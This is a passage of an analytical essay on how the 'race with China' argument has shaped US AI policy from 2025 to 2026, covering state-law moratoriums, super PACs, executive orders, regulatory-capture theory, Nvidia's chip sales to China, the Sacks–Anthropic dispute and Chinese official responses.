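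In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. That month Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on winning this race and said the country should out-innovate China and not burden developers with European-style regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, and Cruz voted with the majority once the measure had lost its support.

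President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. The New Republic described a draft executive order that would cut funding to states with laws like SB 53, on the grounds that the country was in a "race with our adversaries". Trump signed a version in December 2025. A president can use such an order to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding, but not to repeal their laws.

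### Political funds

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured what it called a pro-AI agenda and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for California politics and another for candidates in state elections.

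Meta also funds the American Edge Project, the group behind the advertisement with the Tiananmen photograph. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, had argued that a rush of uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead. In 2026 he claimed that Beijing could not build as fast as the United States and so was trying to talk Americans out of building data centres. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, experts said it was far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving this opposition. Samm Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably just taking advantage of American discontent. Kelly's charge is harsher than the usual one that opponents overlook China, because it portrays people who object to a data centre as instruments of Chinese propaganda.

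Supporters of regulation have political funds too. Hyams, who in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) urged the United States and China to make AI safety a shared priority, sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs AI rules. Readers who discount Leading the Future because of its donors should be equally cautious about Hyams.

The size of these funds shows how much their donors care about AI policy, but it is weak evidence of what voters think of the China argument.

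### The executive order of May 2026

The argument's most visible success came in the White House. After Anthropic showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call the order about as modest a measure on frontier AI as the government could write. Most of the draft dealt with the government's own cyber defences, and one clause said the section on model access did not authorise mandatory licensing.

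Trump invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, who were both developing advanced models of their own, made similar calls.

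Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order, so the industry was not united in resisting regulation. China may not have been the deciding consideration. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he may have used the China argument as a respectable reason for something he already wanted to do.

The victory was also partial. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that on 2 June Trump signed a version that asked companies for up to 30 days of access. The phone calls had delayed the order by 12 days. The maximum access period was also two-thirds shorter than before, but the reports don't establish that the calls caused this.

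Many of Trump's supporters were unpersuaded. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him to make testing mandatory. In a poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published the poll, so the wording of the questions may have influenced the results, but wording alone probably doesn't explain majorities that large.

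By September, the argument was being used against some of the companies that had helped to popularise it. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. He and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. OpenAI had little reason to be surprised by Trump's refusal, since it had spent 2025 telling the White House that China was the reason to move faster.

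### Research on who uses the argument

AI Now was among the first to describe this history as a pattern. It argues that the race with China went from a sporadic talking point to an institutionalised position, supported by joint bodies of government, military and industry. Its account is good evidence of who said what. But AI Now also calls the industry's use of the argument cynical, which is a claim about motives, and public statements can't show whether the people making the argument are cynical or sincerely believe something that also profits them.

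The fullest recent study, *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is a history of how the technology industry has used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric. Liu's article for Transformer, based largely on the study, follows the narrative from China's 2017 national AI plan to 2026 through testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, government contracts and interviews with China specialists.

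It finds that the same narrative supported nearly opposite policies under two presidents. Under Biden, the race was a reason for containment, which matched the views of Anthropic and several research institutes. Under Trump, it became a reason for deregulation and diffusion, which investors and companies close to the new White House favoured. This suggests that "we must beat China" places few limits on what a government does next, and lobbyists compete to shape the policy that follows.

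The article concedes that some people who make the argument are true believers with legitimate concerns. According to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a vast project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. The article quotes one official who later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

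Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is part of the story. The funder concentrates on global catastrophic risks and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu names it as a backer of two research institutes that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, and describes its close links with Anthropic. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. A finding that companies use China to block safety rules suits such a funder, but it counts in the article's favour that it includes unwelcome passages about the funder's own grantees.

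This history shows that companies repeatedly used the argument and often stood to gain, but it doesn't show how many decisions the argument changed. Measuring that would require comparing similar proposals, some that drew warnings about China and some that didn't. The two California bills offer only a rough version of that comparison.

The narrative also comes from outside the companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy literature, finds that state officials and policy commentators largely drive it because they see AI as important to national security and ideological competition. Critics in that literature say that it also promotes commercial interests. Both accounts can be true, because officials who sincerely fear China are receptive to companies that want a rule withdrawn.

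### Whether deregulation would protect the lead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sets motives aside and examines the belief that removing safety rules would bring the promised security. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

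Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that the few months gained by deregulating would secure a lasting advantage. But the figure is conclusive only for people who expect the competition to last many years. Someone who believes that AI will soon be decisive could draw the opposite lesson, since a narrow lead makes each month more valuable.

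On the second, Abiri says companies report that well-designed rules streamline their work, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is limited because an emissions standard creates demand for cleaner cars, while a requirement to test AI models for dangerous abilities creates no obvious new product. On the third, Abiri argues that deregulation would leave Americans more exposed to disinformation, engineered pathogens and, eventually, AI that escapes control. This objection is harder for safer-hands advocates to dismiss, because they also claim to care about safety.

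Abiri sees a similar dynamic in Beijing. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, apparently to help Chinese developers. The relaxation was limited, since the rules kept security assessments, algorithm filings and political restrictions on content. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial because its deliberations are closed. If both governments do loosen rules out of fear of each other, each will see the other's reluctance to regulate as evidence that it must hurry.

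### The cost of a patchwork and the cost of safety rules

The industry's best reply is that regulation has costs, and that fifty states writing separate rules would multiply them. A company that sells nationally has to follow each state's law or build its product to the strictest. Large companies can hire lawyers for this, but a start-up may not be able to. This argument does not depend on competition with China.

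Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and opposes the lobbying, fears that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would lead small organisations to avoid AI altogether. As he describes it, the act would require schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions about people to assess possible discrimination every year, tell those affected that they are using AI, and let them appeal. He thinks lower adoption would matter for the competition with China, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use quickly across its economy.

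The patchwork complaint is weaker against frontier safety laws, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar requirements, including published safety policies, tests for dangerous abilities and reports to the government. A company that prepares for one has done much of the work for the other. The complaint also supports having a single federal rule rather than none. Alexander mentions a federal proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that would override state laws while keeping similar duties. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules for ten years without first replacing them with a federal safety law.

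Alexander accepts that America should win and calculates what safety rules would cost it. He estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. Writing in 2025, he expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for outside audits and technology to verify where chips are, which he considers the next likely demands.

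If the United States starts with ten times China's compute and its training runs become 2% more expensive, its effective advantage falls to about 9.8 times. Alexander's 1% figure comes from informal conversations, but even if it were five times too low, the advantage would still be about ninefold.

He also doubts that the effect is negative at all. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies. Location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. These benefits are speculative, but preventing a single theft of a leading model could easily outweigh the costs of testing.

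His calculation measures delay only in money. In June, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A 90-day wait before release equals a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day wait equals a ninth to a sixth. Measured this way, the delay looks far from trivial. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, also accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback. They question whether the government's testing centre could keep up, citing a three-month period in which companies released six models.

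But a developer can keep working while officials test a model before release. It can train the next model and use the finished one internally. Chinese companies would also have to wait longer before they could distil the new model. The developer's only certain loss is up to three months of sales and customer use, which under a voluntary scheme it may lose to an American competitor that declines to take part. Some of the competition that such a rule disrupts is therefore among American companies.

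Alexander compares how safety rules would affect the American lead over China with how selling China chips would. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Direct sales of an advanced Nvidia chip, which were then under discussion, would cut the ratio to about two. Washington has since allowed some of these sales, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes as a sign that even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

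David Sacks opposed safety regulation because it might lose America its lead, yet he favoured selling more chips abroad, out of the diffusionist worry that export controls push China to make its own. Anyone who supports those sales for that reason accepts a large loss of relative compute in exchange for another benefit. They can't then reject a safety rule merely because it would set the United States back one or two percent.

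## Critics who see established firms capturing export-control and security policy

Export controls and security rules affect which companies can sell AI, to whom, and at what cost. Some critics accuse established firms of regulatory capture. They believe these firms have used the safer-hands argument for their own profit, by persuading the government to restrict Chinese competitors, free models or smaller American rivals in the name of national security. This criticism concerns firms that want such rules, rather than companies that cite China to defeat a rule.

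### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in a 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. He recommended looking at who gained and who lost from a law to find its real purpose.

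Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules can also have sincere supporters. Baptists, who worried about drinking, campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to shut. In AI policy, the Baptists would be safety researchers and security analysts who fear what China might do, and the bootleggers would be companies that profit from holding Chinese rivals back. The comparison helps explain how a policy wins support, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is good, since Sunday closing has the same effect on public health whether or not bootleggers support it.

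Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people find capture far too easily. Every policy makes somebody better off, so anyone who follows Stigler's advice to look for winners will find some. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, told a railroad president that the federal commission overseeing railroads could be very useful to the industry. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, expected them to.

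Carpenter and Moss ask three things of a critic who alleges capture. The critic should define the public interest in a way that could turn out to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, the critic should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. In weak capture, an industry makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. People who allege capture often want to abolish a rule when repairing it might be enough.

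Capture is likely in AI policy because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials rely on those firms for expertise. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), were among the first to map how companies might use these advantages in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other specialists, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. One example of agenda-setting was the claim that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI arms race with China.

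Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one, an economist, thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviews date from early 2024 and concern AI regulation in general, so they are only indirect evidence about export controls. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that some critics consider part of the problem.

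Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Appeals to the national interest were among the three most common justifications. The researchers want the public to treat the problem as an emergency, but they say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Many of the instances would show only that companies tried to influence policy, not that they succeeded at the public's expense.

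### Who gains from each policy

Chip controls help American companies that sell access to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Their Chinese competitors have less compute, and when chips are scarce, American buyers can get the ones Nvidia can't sell in China. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales but help Huawei, because its Chinese customers have fewer alternatives.

William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that China is both the best customer of American high-tech companies and their biggest threat, and that the companies need revenue from China to develop their next products. He also warns that overly strict controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as he says happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites.

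Curbs on distillation protect developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models other companies copy. Customers who buy cheap Chinese models would probably pay more. The effect on American start-ups depends on the wording. A rule against opening thousands of fraudulent accounts would barely affect them, while a general ban on training with another model's outputs would let the largest laboratories block domestic competitors as well.

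Limits on open-weight models would benefit much the same companies, because it is hard to charge for a model when a free one is nearly as good. Security and testing rules favour large firms less directly, since much of the cost is the same regardless of company size. Scott Alexander assumed a company would spend $25 million on its own safety testing. That is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $65 billion according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. For a start-up with revenue of $100 million, it would be 25%.

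Anthropic therefore stands to gain something from all four policies, and it has asked for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing. That is a good reason to look for capture. But other rich companies want the opposite on chips. Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has resisted stronger export controls, and that Nvidia called the controls "misguided". Because large American companies disagree about chip controls, almost any decision on them will please at least one.

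### The networks behind the controls

Critics often begin with Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 report, the commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Many of its members were technology industry insiders, so they were recommending that the government buy more of their industry's products.

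Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Another was Tarun Chhabra, who became a White House adviser and later defended the controls before the Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

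Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded CSET and RAND. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had once given OpenAI $30 million, and Coefficient Giving's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

These links show how a small group with similar ideas came to influence policy, but they are much weaker evidence that AI companies captured it. The first controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, when Anthropic was a young company without a public model, and Nvidia was the established American firm with the most to lose. A foundation that worries about global catastrophes is closer to Yandle's Baptists than to his bootleggers. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a policy, but a critic who accuses the foundation of capture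 would have to explain how the controls harmed the public.

Military suppliers had a more obvious commercial interest. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies campaigned for the spending. To show capture, critics would also need evidence that the Pentagon bought things it didn't need, or that it would have spent less without the companies' warnings.

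People can also profit from their own forecasts. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

Under Trump, a different group gained influence, and many of its members wanted to sell more chips abroad. David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who also holds a senior technology post, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Nvidia's gift seems unlikely to have bought it special favour, since the others gave the same amount, so the appointments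 are probably better evidence of influence.

### Nvidia and the sale of chips to China

In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). That consensus broke down within months. The Commerce Department had blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's export limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied Trump, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips, and Trump dropped the ban. A group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the decision a strategic misstep.

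Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The remark angered officials in Beijing, who told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

The more powerful H200 had a similar history. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US began to consider applications individually. The change followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. The government also had a financial interest, because the chips passed through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200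 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. By August some chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

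In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put at $115.8 billion. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang after he resigned the week before, announced that these shipments had stopped. She gave no reason, though new US export rules had come out the previous day. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

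Of all the decisions in this dispute, the chip sales come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Nvidia openly wanted the change, its chief executive lobbied the president for it, and policy twice moved in its direction. Whether policy also moved away from the public interest depends on whether one favors containment or diffusion. Someone who wants to contain China would say it plainly did, because direct sales of advanced chips would sharply reduce the American advantage in compute, while a diffusionist would say that Chinese dependence on American chips makes the United States safer.

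It is also unclear how much Huang's lobbying mattered. Trump was negotiating with Beijing over trade, and American industry relied on Chinese minerals, so he had other reasons to make a concession. Even after Washington allowed the sales, the Chinese government had much influence over how many chips Nvidia could sell.

Critics accuse Anthropic of using security policy against its competitors, but Washington rejected the company's request to block sales of powerful chips to China. If that decision was the result of capture, the company responsible wanted looser controls.

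### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's replies

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* asks whether both sides were hypocritical. Sacks and several of his colleagues came from wealthy technology interests, and Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance a technology it said people should fear.

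Amodei replied the following week. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reports that he cited the company's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI Action Plan, its hiring of senior former Trump officials and its preference for a national standard over separate state laws. These points reasonably answered another of Sacks's complaints, that Anthropic was positioning itself as a foe of the administration, but they do little to rebut the charge of capture. People who study capture watch for companies that hire former officials, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees had already described this "revolving door" in Congress.

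Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. He said Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models. This time Amodei answered directly, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also favoured rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

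The exemptions are a good answer for small start-ups, which might never have to pay for the tests. They don't protect a company that has just grown large enough to compete with Anthropic, which is the kind of company an incumbent has most reason to fear. But a competitor of that size already spends so much on training that $25 million for testing would make little difference. Delay could matter more. Sacks predicted long queues for approval under what he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. But Anthropic's models would wait in the same queue, and it would lose more sales than a smaller company for every month of delay.

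Kahn compares the rules to food-safety laws for restaurants. Large chains can probably comply with these laws more easily than family businesses can, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its residents are better off with the laws. Carpenter and Moss would call such an advantage weak capture at most, and only if the chains had worked to distort the laws.

The accusation reflects a real disagreement about who should have powerful AI. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is too powerful to centralise. A reader can hold either view without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere.

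### The slowdown plan and Anthropic's draft bill

Sacks thinks Anthropic seeks too much regulation, but Karpf accuses it of nearly the opposite. Karpf thinks Amodei's September 2026 slowdown plan would let the AI industry regulate itself, through a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic.

The main example is the plan's outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, who would work inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the employees nearby would eventually apply for one. Paying evaluators similar salaries would require money from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship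 between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Karpf's argument is more useful than the claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which only infers motives from results. He identifies a way capture could happen, and a government could prevent it by paying the evaluators itself and giving them legal powers. Amodei might not object, since in June he had asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. The accusation that he wants self-regulation fits the opening steps of the slowdown plan better than his policy as a whole.

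Anthropic's draft legislation partly supports Karpf's argument. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

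A company that wanted to burden its competitors with regulation would probably have written a stricter bill, so the draft is evidence against Sacks's theory. The draft looks more like the danger that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, in which companies help write weak rules for themselves. But Congress had not adopted it, so it did not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a change in policy.

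The slowdown plan also led chatbot subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competitors who agree to hold back their products can harm customers even if they do it for safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

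A government waiver would make the plan somewhat resemble the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the nearest to a full demonstration of capture, although they doubt the evidence even there. The Board controlled which companies could enter the American airline business, and its critics accused it of running a cartel for the existing airlines. Unlike the Board, which kept newcomers out, a slowdown that bound only the leading laboratories would give everyone else time to catch up, so it would serve the leaders commercially only if the government restrained their challengers as well. The lawsuit also depends on proving an agreement, and executives who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one.

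### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A company that had captured American security policy would not expect the government to use that policy against its best models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter, issued under Lutnick, with instructions to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

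The official concern was that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not control its regulator in either account. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US had historically reserved for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow.

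The order followed a crude version of Anthropic's reasoning about keeping frontier models away from adversaries. Officials sorted people by nationality, which is a much worse guide to danger than the ownership test Anthropic applies to its customers. The order classed a Canadian engineer at Anthropic as a foreign national, just as it did a Chinese intelligence officer.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic did not control security policy under Trump. It is weaker evidence about the Biden years, when people with links to the company's supporters held senior posts. But Carpenter and Moss define capture as consistent or repeated, and Anthropic lost on both chip sales and access to its own models.

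OpenAI benefited from the order, which did not restrict its GPT-5.5 model. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, though an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had done so more often. For almost three weeks, customers who needed a model with these abilities had an obvious reason to switch to OpenAI. This benefit would count as capture only if OpenAI had done something to obtain it. Cody calls the government hypocritical for sparing GPT-5.5 but offers no evidence that OpenAI asked for this. Someone who looked only at who won and who lost, as Stigler advised, might still conclude that OpenAI had arranged the order.

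## How Chinese commentators answer the argument

Many Chinese commentators agree with Anthropic's American critics that the company is protecting its business. Officials also accuse the United States of trying to preserve its technological power. Academics and industry experts examine how warning about AI's dangers helps Anthropic against competitors and with investors, while engineers worry more about who will get to use the best models. Few of them publicly discuss whether the Chinese government would misuse AI, the part of the argument that censorship makes hardest to answer.

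### State media and ministries

The state-backed newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's slowdown essay in an editorial within two days of its publication. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance. It added that shutting China out of AI innovation would make humans more likely to lose control of the technology.

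The point about losing control is the stronger one. If Chinese and American researchers can't tell each other what went wrong, each side has to discover the same failures for itself. The complaint about governance is weaker, because Amodei's plan ends in coordination with authoritarian governments. But democracies would agree on their standards first, so Beijing could reasonably object to joining late, on terms others had written.

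*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, gives a more commercial explanation of Anthropic's May paper. It accuses the company of portraying Chinese laboratories as dependent on American chips and distillation to make itself look superior, using Washington to weaken its rivals, and seeking government help to sell its products abroad. It also argues that a technology company should not advise a government on containing China, and points to Anthropic's job advertisements for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year.

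The reporters attribute all this to price. They cite an analysis in which text from Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as text from OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Fortune (2026) found a similar gap in July, when a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that charges more than 50 times as much as a competitor has an obvious reason to want that competitor restricted.

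On chip dependence, Anthropic replies that executives at Chinese laboratories themselves say the export controls are holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A founder has little reason to advertise a weakness that doesn't exist, although he might say this to win state support. Chinese companies' purchases also support the reply. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, includes a June report that large companies were increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly instead of through intermediaries, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were as good. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an industry building around a shortage of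 compute.

Anthropic is therefore not belittling Chinese laboratories when it says that they need American chips. But this reply doesn't answer the accusation that Anthropic wants to weaken its rivals, because export controls would weaken them only if the controls worked.

China's ministries have concentrated on distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims smears, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The next day, the Ministry of Commerce described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry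 also accused Washington of double standards and of defending a monopoly in computing power and data.

The comparison with American companies leaves out whether the developer gave permission. DeepSeek releases most of its downloadable models under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The ministry answers that some of the American rules are illegitimate. In a passage that Bishop (2026) translated in *Deflation over for now; MOFCOM responds to US distillation advisory*, it complains of "unfair terms" in user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions, and suspects the security agencies of endorsing them. The complaint about the restrictions is reasonable, but it doesn't justify opening fraudulent accounts to get round them.

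Chinese media have a better example of a double standard. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, several outlets called Anthropic a thief crying thief because it had trained its own models on internet data scraped without authorisation. Anthropic could answer that scraping public text differs from copying a finished product, but many writers whose work it used would not accept the distinction.

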